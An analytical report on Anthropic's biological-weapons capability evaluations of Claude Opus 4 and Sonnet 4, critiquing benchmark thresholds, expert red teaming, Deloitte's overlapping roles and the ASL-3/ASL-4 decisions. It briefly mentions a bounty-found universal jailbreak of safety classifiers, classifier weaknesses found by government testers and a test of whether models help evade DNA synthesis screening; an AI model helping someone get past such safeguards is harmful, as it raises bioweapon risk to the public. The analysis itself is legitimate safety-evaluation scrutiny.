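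Later models soon passed both tasks. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 on task 1 and 0.88 on task 2, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.845 and 0.912. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 had exceeded Sonnet 4.5's scores, but it did so only on task 2. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's strongest biology model at the time, so its lower score on task 1 suggests that the task had stopped distinguishing between strong models. Opus 4 had already come within a few points of these task 1 scores in May 2025.

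## The tests of biological knowledge, laboratory skill and design

Anthropic's other biology tests are shorter than the virology tasks, and most consist of separate questions. Ho and Berg estimate that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A company can run such tests on every new model and compare the scores with its rivals' scores. Anthropic used three of the tests below to look for ASL-3 abilities and the last two for ASL-4 abilities, and it listed the DNA screening test under neither level.

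| Test | Threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four parts | Not reached | Close on three parts | Reached on three parts |
| DNA synthesis screening | Completing the whole task | Not completed | Not completed | Not completed |
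| Creative biology | None | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Computational biology | A rule-out bar for each of six tasks | Clearly below on four | Clearly below on four | Clearly below on four |

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues at SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions are about how to fix problems in virology experiments, and often include an image to interpret. SecureBio wanted questions that matter in practice, that draw on tacit knowledge and that nobody can answer by searching the internet. In the version Anthropic used, each question comes with several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones.

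Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%, even though they answered questions only in their own sub-areas. Their scores were low partly because the marking is strict. If a virologist judges each of a question's five statements correctly 74% of the time, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74 to the fifth power, or about 22%. A model that judged 85% of the statements correctly would score 44%, twice as much. So a large lead on this test can come from a moderate advantage in knowledge.

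Anthropic set its threshold at the experts' average, and all three Claude models exceeded it. Opus 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Sonnet 4 did worse. Anthropic showed the scores only in a chart.

The threshold was new. In February, Anthropic had collected its own expert scores with Deloitte for some of the questions, and found that experts did well only in their own specialities. The threshold then required a model to perform consistently at expert level in every speciality, which probably no single virologist could do. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had surpassed the human baseline, but did not say whether it met this stricter condition. The new threshold, a simple average, is easier to reach because a model's strong areas can make up for its weak ones. This makes it more cautious for a rule-out test, since fewer models fall below it.

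Anthropic then declared the test saturated, which Ho and Berg think was probably a mistake. The best score when they wrote was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, and they considered it implausible that faulty questions accounted for the remaining half. The disagreement is mostly about what "saturated" means. Ho and Berg call a test saturated when scores approach the maximum. Anthropic only needed to know whether it could still use the test to clear a model, and it could not clear any of these three, including Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2. The test could still show which of two models knew more virology.

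Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative about biological risk than the other public tests because it targets practical knowledge of working with viruses. They think a model that beats experts on it could plausibly help an amateur, although they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions. Like other written tests, it does not measure the physical side of tacit knowledge, but they note that expert virologists do not seem to consider that a much bigger obstacle than other obstacles.

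### The bioweapons knowledge questions

Staff at Deloitte with biosecurity experience wrote 33 questions about biological weapons. In summer 2024, three groups answered them for comparison: novices with STEM degrees, people with degrees in relevant fields, and experts with relevant PhDs. Outside experts mark the answers by hand, using a separate rubric for each question. Anthropic treats the model as a stand-in for a novice with AI help. The model reaches the threshold if it matches or beats the experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27.

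Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17 questions. Anthropic called this well below the threshold and slightly lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 18. But in February Anthropic had reported a score of 17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it did not explain the discrepancy. A difference of one question means little, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had marked the answers by hand.

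Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, calls this threshold "absurd", as he does the one in the acquisition trial, but does not explain why there. A comparison of two human experts makes the point clearer. If they know the subject equally well, each will give the better answer to about half of the 33 questions, or 16 or 17. Opus 4's score is therefore roughly what a PhD-level specialist would achieve against other specialists.

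To win 27 questions, a model has to be far better than an expert. If each question were a coin toss between two equal experts, either of them would win 27 or more about once in 6,000 tests. Ties count in the model's favour, which makes the threshold somewhat easier to reach, but it is still a strange threshold when the danger is help for novices. A novice who could answer half of these questions better than an expert would already have gained a great deal. Anthropic also collected novices' answers but did not use them in its threshold.

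A high bar makes some sense because a long process needs good answers at nearly every step, but an answer can be worse than an expert's and still be good enough. Anthropic does not say how many of Opus 4's other 16 answers were adequate. To someone trying to follow them, that would matter more than whether they matched an expert's.

The questions also did not distinguish between the two new models, although people with Opus 4 did much better than people with Sonnet 4 in the acquisition trial. Isolated questions may not measure whatever made Opus 4 more useful over two days of planning, or the unreliable marking may have hidden a real difference. Anthropic still listed the questions among its ASL-3 tests in the Opus 4.5 system card but reported no score for them.

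### LAB-Bench and the DNA screening test

The research organisation FutureHouse published LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of skills used in biological research, in 2024. Anthropic used the four parts it considered most relevant to expert skill. In these, the model must interpret scientific figures, find errors in laboratory protocols, manipulate DNA sequences and plan molecular cloning (copying and joining pieces of DNA). A model reaches the threshold only if it performs at least as well as humans on all four.

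Anthropic reported that Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on protocols, sequences and cloning, but scored well below it on figures. Sonnet 4 was close to the baseline on the same three parts. Both models were therefore below the threshold.

However, Anthropic had declared this test saturated in February. In May it again reported scores and a threshold for the test, but did not repeat that judgement. Stein-Perlman noticed the omission and cited it as an example of companies doing dubious-seeming things without explaining their reasoning. If the February judgement was right, both Claude 4 models' failure to reach the threshold was meaningless. If Anthropic had changed its mind, it should have explained why, especially since Sonnet 4 outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three of the four parts.

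Requiring human-level performance on every part also means that one weakness can keep a model below the threshold indefinitely. By November 2025, Anthropic had recorded that Opus 4.5 scored 91% on protocols, 85% on sequences and 76% on cloning, but the model remained below the threshold because it scored 69% on figures, even with a tool for zooming in on images. A novice could presumably partly make up for that weakness by describing a figure to the model or reading it without help.

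Anthropic ran the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models without search or biological software, although an attacker would have both. This affects the DNA sequence questions most, because many of them are much easier with specialised software.

FutureHouse made the protocol questions by inserting errors into published protocols. Ho and Berg argue that it is unclear how closely these errors resemble the mistakes people make in a laboratory, and that an attacker could simply look up the correct protocol. They conclude that LAB-Bench is less informative about biological risk than the virology test.

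Later work by some of the test's creators suggests that high scores on LAB-Bench overstated what models could do. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the original used multiple-choice answers to make marking easier and that its tasks were somewhat unrealistic. The new version has more than 1,900 tasks, mostly with open answers. Some require models to find the right paper or read DNA sequences from files, and the cloning tasks require a complete design, which software checks. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model and the type of task. Laurent and colleagues also repeat an earlier warning about the human scores for the cloning questions, on which models had by then overtaken people.

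SecureBio's DNA screening test gave a more reassuring result. Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the test examines whether a model could help someone get past those checks. No model completed the whole task in May 2025, and neither did Opus 4.5 in November. This is useful evidence about one obstacle, but a model that fails this test could still help a novice with many others.

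### Creative biology

The ASL-4 threshold concerns help for state weapons programmes, so Anthropic's tests for it require more original work. SecureBio wrote questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. The questions were meant to measure the kind of creativity that a designer of new weapons would need, without producing dangerous information.

Anthropic considered the results hard to interpret. It expected that a low-scoring model would be unable to help with creative weapons development, but it did not know what score should count as a pass, and no human baseline existed yet. SecureBio's researchers guessed that experts would score about 10%, and biology PhDs later averaged 14% on some of the questions in a preliminary trial. Opus 4 averaged 45%, about three times the PhDs' average, but Anthropic still judged it to be far from ASL-4.

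Anthropic compared the new models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 0.41, rather than with a threshold. A similar score would be weak evidence against a large increase in ability. Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.37. Both counted as similar because Anthropic gave margins of 0.08 for the new models and 0.1 for the old one.

Counting only the best of 30 attempts at each question, Opus 4 scores 0.81 and Sonnet 4 scores 0.74. If each answer is either right or wrong, Opus 4 failed every attempt at 19% of the questions and was right in about 56% of its attempts at the rest, which is why its average was only 0.45.

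Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were correct, the same reason it later gave for Sonnet 4.5. This argument is convincing for a novice. It is weaker for a state programme, which is the threat the test's threshold is meant to address, because such a programme has scientists and laboratories and could try several of the more promising answers. Testing biological designs is slow and expensive, so it would still not get the full benefit of 30 attempts, and the score that best represents it is probably somewhere between the two.

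Anthropic warned that comparing each model with an earlier one risks a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small changes hides the crossing of an important line. For that reason, it did not treat the test as strong evidence against ASL-4. Later scores fit this warning, rising from 0.41 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.45 with Opus 4 in May, 0.488 with Opus 4.1 in August and 0.524 with Opus 4.5 in November. Each increase was smaller than the margin of 0.08, but the total was more than 0.11 in nine months. Some of the rise may be due to reporting, because by November Anthropic was giving the highest score from any snapshot.

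### Computational biology

Anthropic developed six further tasks with Faculty, an AI company. They involve analysing and engineering pathogens on a computer, and the model has to use specialised software, search large databases and correct its own errors. The model can earn partial credit. Outside partners helped set a lower and an upper threshold for each task, and Anthropic staff and Faculty specialists read through the model's work.

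On four of the six tasks, all three Claude models clearly scored below the lower threshold, which served as the rule-out bar. Half of the Claude 4 models' attempts at task 2 scored above that threshold, as did a substantial number of their attempts at task 4.

Some of the tasks also had a small amount of data leakage. A model could score very high by finding the answer in the scientific literature or remembering it from training, without doing the analysis. Anthropic discounted such results because it wanted to know whether the models could help with new pathogens, for which no published answer would exist.

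Leakage can only raise scores, so it does not undermine the four low results, and the models' real ability on those tasks may have been even lower. The high scores on tasks 2 and 4 are harder to judge because Anthropic did not say which tasks were affected. Those scores may mean very little if the answers had leaked; otherwise, the models could already do part of the work that the test was designed to detect.

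Six months later, Opus 4.5 crossed the lower threshold on three of the six tasks, and Anthropic noted that earlier models had already crossed the same three. Anthropic had also added a test of basic data analysis, reasoning that a model unable to speed up experts at basic tasks was unlikely to reach ASL-4. Opus 4.5 scored 0.73 on the questions that human experts had also answered, while the experts scored 0.62. Anthropic took this only as an early sign of increasing ability.

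### Why low scores are more informative

Ho and Berg regard poor performance on tests like these as a good sign, but strong performance as "highly ambiguous". A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 60% of the time, because models can learn a lot of biology from textbooks and papers without being much use to an attacker. Failing the test would lower the chance that the new model is dangerous to 3%, while passing would raise it only to 28%.

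A harder and more realistic test makes a pass more informative. If only 20% of harmless models could pass it, a pass would raise the chance of danger to 54%. Ho and Berg therefore take high scores on the virology test more seriously than high scores on LAB-Bench.

A low score is reassuring only if a dangerous model would rarely get one, and that depends on how well the testers get the model to perform. If poor prompting or missing tools made a dangerous model fail a third of the time, a failure in the first example would reduce the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 17%.

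Stein-Perlman argues that companies often underestimate their models in this way. In one of his examples, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) on a group of AI research tasks, where METR, an independent evaluator, had previously got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because its infrastructure was different, but a gap that large shows how much a result can depend on the set-up.

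By May 2025, Anthropic's written tests could no longer do much to rule out ASL-3, though their weaknesses did not show that Opus 4 was dangerous. Every model passed the virology test, the company had already discounted LAB-Bench, and the knowledge questions had an extreme threshold and unreliable marking.

### Virology scores since Claude 4

Models have since moved further ahead of the experts on the virology test. Anthropic reported 42.9% for Opus 4.1 and 47.7% for Opus 4.5, the latter more than twice the experts' average of 22.1%. Ho and Berg pointed out that the test still leaves room for higher scores, but a model's margin over the experts does not show whether novices could build a weapon with its help.

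High scores are no longer limited to models that companies keep on their own servers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and places it among the top performers on the text-only part of the virology test, where experts average 21.1%. Someone who downloads such a model can run it without external classifiers like those Anthropic put around Opus 4.

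As written tests become less able to show that a model is below a risk threshold, companies have to rely more on specialists' judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an assessment of a later Anthropic decision, agrees that the model probably had not reached the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but criticizes the decision for depending "inordinately" on subjective and time-consuming evaluations by a few human experts.

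## What expert red teams reported

Anthropic also asked specialists to question the models at length and judge how dangerous they were. In this method, called expert red teaming, a specialist who gets a worrying answer can press for more detail, change the scenario or test whether the model identifies its own mistake. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit group of major AI developers, describes such exercises as dynamic, adversarial and interactive, while benchmarks are meant to be easy to repeat. Anthropic organised one exercise for the ASL-3 threshold, which concerns help for novices, and another for the ASL-4 threshold, which concerns help for state programmes.

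### Deloitte's three days with the models

Deloitte staff with extensive biosecurity experience ran the ASL-3 exercise over three days. They held long conversations with Claude about difficult problems in weapons development and looked for where its help failed. They used both helpful-only and standard models, but Anthropic does not say which findings came from which models. If only the helpful-only models gave dangerous help, the risk would depend on how easily an attacker could get past the standard models' refusals.

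Anthropic asked the experts for a detailed report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harmful use, and set no pass mark. That question is close to the decision the company had to make, but it differs from the one in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is whether a model can significantly assist people with basic scientific training. For example, an expert might think a model could significantly help such people, but that its ordinary refusals would stop most of them from getting that help.

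Anthropic has not published Deloitte's report, and its system card summarises the findings in three sentences. The experts saw substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. Sonnet 4 had improved in some parts, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have prevented real-world success "for many actors".

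Anthropic also writes in the card that Opus 4 gave more accurate and complete answers on some weapons-related topics but still did poorly in other key parts of the process. Deloitte found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4, and Anthropic later cited this ranking in its case for keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

The summary answers Anthropic's question for Sonnet 4. For Opus 4, it reports only that risk rose in parts of the process, which leaves the question open because a novice who gets much better help with some steps may still fail at another. The experts may have given an overall verdict on Opus 4 in their full report, but no such verdict is public.

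The phrase "many actors" is also hard to interpret. In February, some specialists thought nobody could succeed from start to finish with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's help, but the May wording leaves open the possibility that some people could. The finding is much more serious if those people include persistent novices than if they are all trained biologists who can spot and correct the model's errors, because the ASL-3 threshold concerns novices.

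The Stack, a technology news site, concluded from the system card that the risks "remain low" and suggested that a cynic might wonder about the marketing value of such warnings. The critical errors do support a low estimate of any one novice's chances, but Anthropic had asked whether the risk would increase, and a small risk can increase substantially and still be small. The Stack also wrote as if Anthropic had placed both models at ASL-3, but the company had treated them differently, partly because Deloitte's experts had distinguished between them.

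Expert red teaming is an imperfect guide to how much a model would help novices. Experts know which follow-up questions to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they may get more out of a model than a novice would. They may also overlook help that seems trivial to them but that a beginner badly needs. The acquisition trial avoided both problems by using novices, although its participants could not judge how close they had come to a workable plan. The two kinds of evidence therefore complement each other, and Opus 4 came out well ahead of Sonnet 4 in both.

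### "Qualitatively differently"

Anthropic also reported that several of its outside red-teaming partners found that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic's report on activating ASL-3 uses "some" instead of "several". Neither account names the partners or explains how Opus 4 differed.

In both documents the remark directly follows a comparison of the models' performance on tests related to CBRN weapons, so it is probably about weapons. It is unlikely to come from the ASL-4 expert, who found Opus 4 about as capable as an earlier model. Deloitte may be one of the partners, but if so, Anthropic did not describe the others' work, unless it was counting Deloitte's staff individually.

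The remark would be more informative if Anthropic had said what the partners saw. A model might seem qualitatively different because it can keep track of a long plan, corrects its own mistakes or writes with more confidence. The first two would make a model more useful to an attacker. More confident writing alone would not help an attacker, and it could mislead a novice who trusted a wrong answer. Anthropic evidently took the remark as a sign of greater ability, since it cited the remark among its reasons for applying ASL-3 to Opus 4.

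### One expert on new weapons

For the ASL-4 exercise, one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days discussing the conception and design of biological weapons with several helpful-only snapshots. Anthropic asked this expert whether releasing the model would meaningfully help other experts develop new biological threats. An expert is well suited to this test because the threshold concerns people who are already highly skilled.

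The expert found that Opus 4 gave some uplift "in at least one place" but was about as capable as a helpful-only snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That snapshot had been far from the ASL-4 threshold, so Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was not an overall advance and was unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree.

This conclusion depends on the earlier judgement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet being right and on one person noticing any important improvement in two days. If a qualified expert had a 30% chance of missing a dangerous advance in that time, three experts working independently would all miss it only about 3% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real experts would share some blind spots, but adding one or two people would have made a reassuring result considerably stronger.

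Later evidence suggests that Opus 4 was somewhat more useful to experts than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for both models from its virus-reconstruction trial with PhD-level experts. Experts using Opus 4 scored 50% on average and made 8.4 critical failures out of a possible 18. Those using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40% and made 9.6.

The uplift ratio was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but part of the gap comes from a lower control score in the Opus 4 trial. The ratios imply that the control group scored about 27% in that trial and 31% in the Sonnet trial. Against a control score of 31%, Opus 4's ratio would have been about 1.6. These results do not contradict the red-teaming expert, who assessed new threats rather than the reconstruction of a virus, but they suggest that "no overall advance" is too sweeping a description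 of Opus 4's value to experts.

Anthropic used the same format for Opus 4.5 in November, with one expert testing it over two days. The expert reported that the model, unlike its predecessors, had produced some creative ideas for enhanced biological threats that seemed credible. It also made fewer critical errors when an expert questioned it. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign and planned more tests. A fixed test might not have revealed the change, since Opus 4.5's score on the creative biology questions had risen only slightly.

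### The government institutes' tests

The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Opus 4 before its release. According to Anthropic, they independently assessed CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities, and were also to receive a minimally redacted copy of the company's internal capabilities report. The system card does not include the institutes' results or describe how they tested biology. It mentions no joint test of Sonnet 4.

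The institutes had been slightly more open about an earlier model. In November 2024, US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* briefly summarized the US institute's biology findings. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, the model performed about as well as comparable models and, in most cases, significantly worse than human experts. When the US institute gave it biological software, its performance improved and sometimes exceeded the experts'. The UK institute withheld its biology findings.

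Anthropic's later account of this work, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), covers safeguards and gives no comparable summary for Opus 4. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US institute's new name.) Government testers found several weaknesses in the classifiers that protect models such as Opus 4, some before release and some after, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifiers. Anthropic also gave the institutes helpful-only models, which it says they could use to measure capabilities, but it reported no measurements.

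UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives biology results only in aggregate, drawn from tests of more than 30 systems over two years. The best models exceeded PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions, but models still struggled to design plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering, from beginning to end. This broadly resembles Anthropic's account of strong knowledge and unreliable work on long tasks. The institute says it did not intend to compare specific models, so the figures cannot show whether it agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.

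The public knows that two governments examined Opus 4 before its release, but not what they concluded about biology. Anthropic gave them access voluntarily. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. The US institute did test Opus 4.5 on biology, with at least two or three days of red teaming. Anthropic again did not report the institute's results separately, and wrote only that red teaming by various outside parties had found some increase in risk.

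### Judgements without published criteria

Outsiders cannot check how Deloitte's experts reached their judgements, because Anthropic published no transcripts and no criteria for what counts as a "substantial" increase in risk. Full transcripts would be dangerous to release, but Anthropic could safely publish much of the other missing information.

Anthropic does not say how many Deloitte staff took part in the red-teaming, whether they knew which model they were questioning, or whether they formed their views separately before comparing them. Testers who expected Opus 4 to be the stronger model might have pressed it harder or read its answers more generously. Experts had disagreed about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, but the May summary gives only a single view for the whole red team. If each expert had rated the model's help at every stage, Anthropic could have published how much the ratings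 differed without naming the stages.

The *Issue Brief* on reporting from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies describe red teamers' expertise in biology and their experience with the model. Anthropic's phrase "extensive biosecurity experience" only partly does this, since it could describe a virologist or a policy specialist. It also doesn't indicate how well the testers knew Claude, which matters because people who are good at prompting a model can get more out of it.

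More detailed standards have so far concentrated on benchmarks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of what companies should disclose about their chemical and biological tests, but its first version covers only benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with that checklist and argues that fuller reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. Fuller reporting is needed at least as much for red teaming, because readers of a red-team summary have only the conclusion.

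An outside assessor could check the evidence without making it public. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends giving a third party all the non-public data, answering its follow-up questions, and letting it publish its conclusions. SecureBio had already done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports. The review also urges Anthropic to recruit more experts, noting that fewer than ten may have taken part in the Mythos 5.1 evaluations.

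### Deloitte's overlapping roles

Deloitte also contributed to three of Anthropic's other ASL-3 tests, and its specialists were among those who advised the company on which threats to worry about.

| Evidence | Deloitte's part | How the Claude 4 models compared |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 red teaming | Questioned the models and judged the risk | Opus 4 clearly ahead |
| Acquisition trial | Graded the plans | Opus 4 well ahead |
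| Multi-step virology tasks | Helped develop them | Opus 4 ahead on both |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Wrote them | Equal |
| Virology Capabilities Test | None reported for Claude 4 | Opus 4 ahead |
| LAB-Bench | None reported | Opus 4 ahead on three of four parts |

Using one firm repeatedly is reasonable because few people know this subject well, and sharing sensitive details with more contractors would create its own risks. But if Deloitte overestimated the importance of one step, that mistake could affect its questions, grading and red teaming, and several tests would then appear to confirm each other. If it overlooked a step, all the tests might miss the same danger.

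Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, then sees two worrying results, each three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. The chance of danger rises to 69% if the results are independent, but only to 43% if the second just repeats the judgement behind the first. The Deloitte evidence probably lies between these extremes, since the novices in the acquisition trial produced their own plans and the virology tasks had two developers besides Deloitte. Anthropic does not say whether the same Deloitte staff worked on more than one of the tests.

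The overlap is unlikely to explain why Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and FutureHouse's LAB-Bench also favoured Opus 4, while Deloitte's questions showed no difference between the models. The overlap is a bigger problem for judging how dangerous Opus 4 was in absolute terms. The SecureBio and FutureHouse tests measure knowledge and laboratory reasoning, but it was Deloitte that graded the acquisition trial and judged that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition process.

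## Why Claude Opus 4 was placed at ASL-3 without confirmation

After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model, which became Claude Opus 4, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before the Responsible Scaling Policy might require them, and it wanted to start early because it expected to revise them repeatedly.

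Before the launch, Anthropic tested the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it had judged that this model did not need them, and offered rewards to outside researchers who could find a universal jailbreak. One did, and Anthropic paid that researcher $25,000 and patched the weakness, as Perrigo reported in TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, 2025).

Preparing early also reduced the risk of a delayed launch. If the tests had failed to rule out the need for ASL-3 and the safeguards had not been ready, the policy would have required Anthropic to find interim measures of equal strength or hold Opus 4 back. "We really don't want to impact customers," Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Perrigo earlier in May.

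Anthropic has described the order of events in two ways. It wrote in the system card that its failure to rule out ASL-3 "led to our precautionary decision". Its report on the safeguards places the decision after the previous launch, which fits better with the months of preparation. If the second account is right, reassuring results would not have kept Opus 4 at ASL-2, at least initially. The tests could still have shown that Opus 4 needed more than ASL-3, or that Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3 too, and Anthropic concentrated on those two questions.

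### Why the results left ASL-3 open

Opus 4's most worrying results came from the acquisition trial, the multi-step virology tasks and Deloitte's red teaming. On most of the shorter tests it did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it could not complete the DNA screening task.

Anthropic summed this up as better biology knowledge in specific areas, better use of tools and "mixed performance on dangerous bioweapons-related knowledge". It concluded that, as a result, it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) puts the burden of proof on the company, and patchy results do not prove that a model lacks the necessary skills.

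A single low score could rule out a threshold if the test measured something that a novice needs and cannot get elsewhere. None of Opus 4's weak results clearly met this condition. The bioweapons knowledge questions were marked unreliably, and a novice who gets a poor answer can look for a better one. The creative and computational biology tests concerned help for state programmes, and the screening test covered only one of many obstacles. The strong results came from the tests that most resembled an attacker's whole task.

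The policy also requires a margin for later improvement, so a model does not qualify for ASL-2 if it is just under the threshold but better prompting could push it over within months. Every novice's plan still contained a critical failure, which was the best argument for clearing Opus 4. But participants with the Claude 4 models made fewer of these errors than the control group, and Anthropic had little reason to think the number would stop falling.

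Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it ...". He worried that a model could help someone like Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995, make a far more destructive weapon. Most terrorist attacks might kill ten or a hundred people, he said, whereas COVID had killed millions. When so many lives could be lost, even a modest chance that Opus 4 was over the threshold could justify the safeguards.

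Kaplan also said that someone could try to make a virus like the one that causes COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The system card contains no claim that strong. He was probably referring to Anthropic's probabilistic model of real-world risk, which the company has not published. If so, outsiders cannot check the evidence for his statement.

### Ruling out ASL-4

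Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to rule out ASL-4, the threshold for models that could help states' weapons programmes. Anthropic concluded from the creative and computational biology tests and one expert's red teaming that it could "confidently rule out ASL-4 capabilities".

That is a lot of confidence to draw from these results. Much of the evidence shows only that Opus 4 was not clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's policy did not yet contain an ASL-4 threshold for biological weapons when 3.7 Sonnet was released. Anthropic also described its work on ASL-4 threats as "still preliminary". The conclusion is still probably right, because the ASL-4 threshold is so high that even a fairly crude test can show a model is far from it.

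Failing to rule out ASL-4 would also have caused Anthropic more difficulty than failing to rule out ASL-3. It had the ASL-3 safeguards ready, but it had no finished standard to apply for ASL-4, because the policy promised details of those safeguards only "in a future update". Anthropic could therefore be strict about the ASL-3 evidence and still release the model, but being strict about the ASL-4 evidence might have stopped the release. Nothing public suggests that this difference influenced the judgement.

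Anthropic became less confident with later models. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it again ruled out ASL-4 for biology but wrote that the conclusion was "less clear" than it would like. This was partly because Anthropic had a limited understanding of state weapons programmes, since much of the relevant information is restricted. Its understanding must have been just as limited in May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

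### Choice or obligation

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it is "required" to use a higher standard if it has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. The word "precautionary" suggests instead that Anthropic did more than it had to. Anthropic encouraged that reading later in the announcement, where it wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs.

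The policy's text mostly supports the second statement. It requires Anthropic to treat an uncertain model as over the threshold, and its glossary describes ASL-3 as the standard a model needs when the company cannot certify it as suitable for ASL-2. The policy gives only two conditions under which Anthropic may deploy a model, with no separate condition for a model whose status is unknown. Either the model is sufficiently far below the thresholds, or it has passed one and Anthropic has put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model does not need still stronger ones.

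The system card supports the same conclusion, since its chapter on the policy opens with the line "RSP safeguards required for Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 Standard". Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, also wrote at the time that the company "had to" turn on the extra safeguards.

The best support for calling the ASL-3 designation a choice is the wording of the footnote on risks Anthropic cannot rule out, in which the company would "thus choose to implement" the safeguards. However, the footnote is attached to the rule about uncertain models, so it can hardly make that rule optional. The policy also doesn't stop Anthropic from using stronger safeguards than it requires.

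Anthropic's two statements are consistent if they refer to different times. When Anthropic first decided to apply the safeguards to its next top model, the decision was voluntary because it had not yet tried and failed to show that the model was safe enough for ASL-2. By May it could not show this for Opus 4, so ASL-2 was no longer an option. The safeguards were then required, and "precautionary" meant that Anthropic had applied them without finding that the model was dangerous.

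Anthropic still had discretion, because its own executives decide whether the evidence is good enough. An executive who wanted to keep the model at ASL-2 could have cited the acceptable uplift ratio in the acquisition trial and the critical failures in every plan. Anthropic showed caution mainly by not accepting that argument.

The distinction matters most for when Anthropic could remove the safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it might do so if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Its policy is stricter, requiring a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold to qualify for ASL-2. A model just below the threshold would therefore meet only the announcement's condition. If ASL-3 was obligatory for Opus 4, only the policy's condition applies.

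### The earlier promise about ASL-4

On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of abandoning one of its first commitments in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). The company had promised in September 2023 to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", but Lovely argued that it was now treating a model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4.

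A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic had changed how the levels work in October 2024. After he published the article, the company added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had been more specific. Anthropic had said that before training an ASL-3 model, it would define both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", meaning tests that would show a model was getting close to them. The current policy contains thresholds but no such tests.

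Lovely is right about the substance, but "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic said in the policy's change log for 31 March 2025 that it had dropped its commitment to define tests for the next level in advance. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, so the commitment would add unnecessary complexity. This was public seven weeks before the release. Lovely later added to his article that a marked-up copy of the policy discussed the change, although the main page listing the policy's versions did not highlight it.

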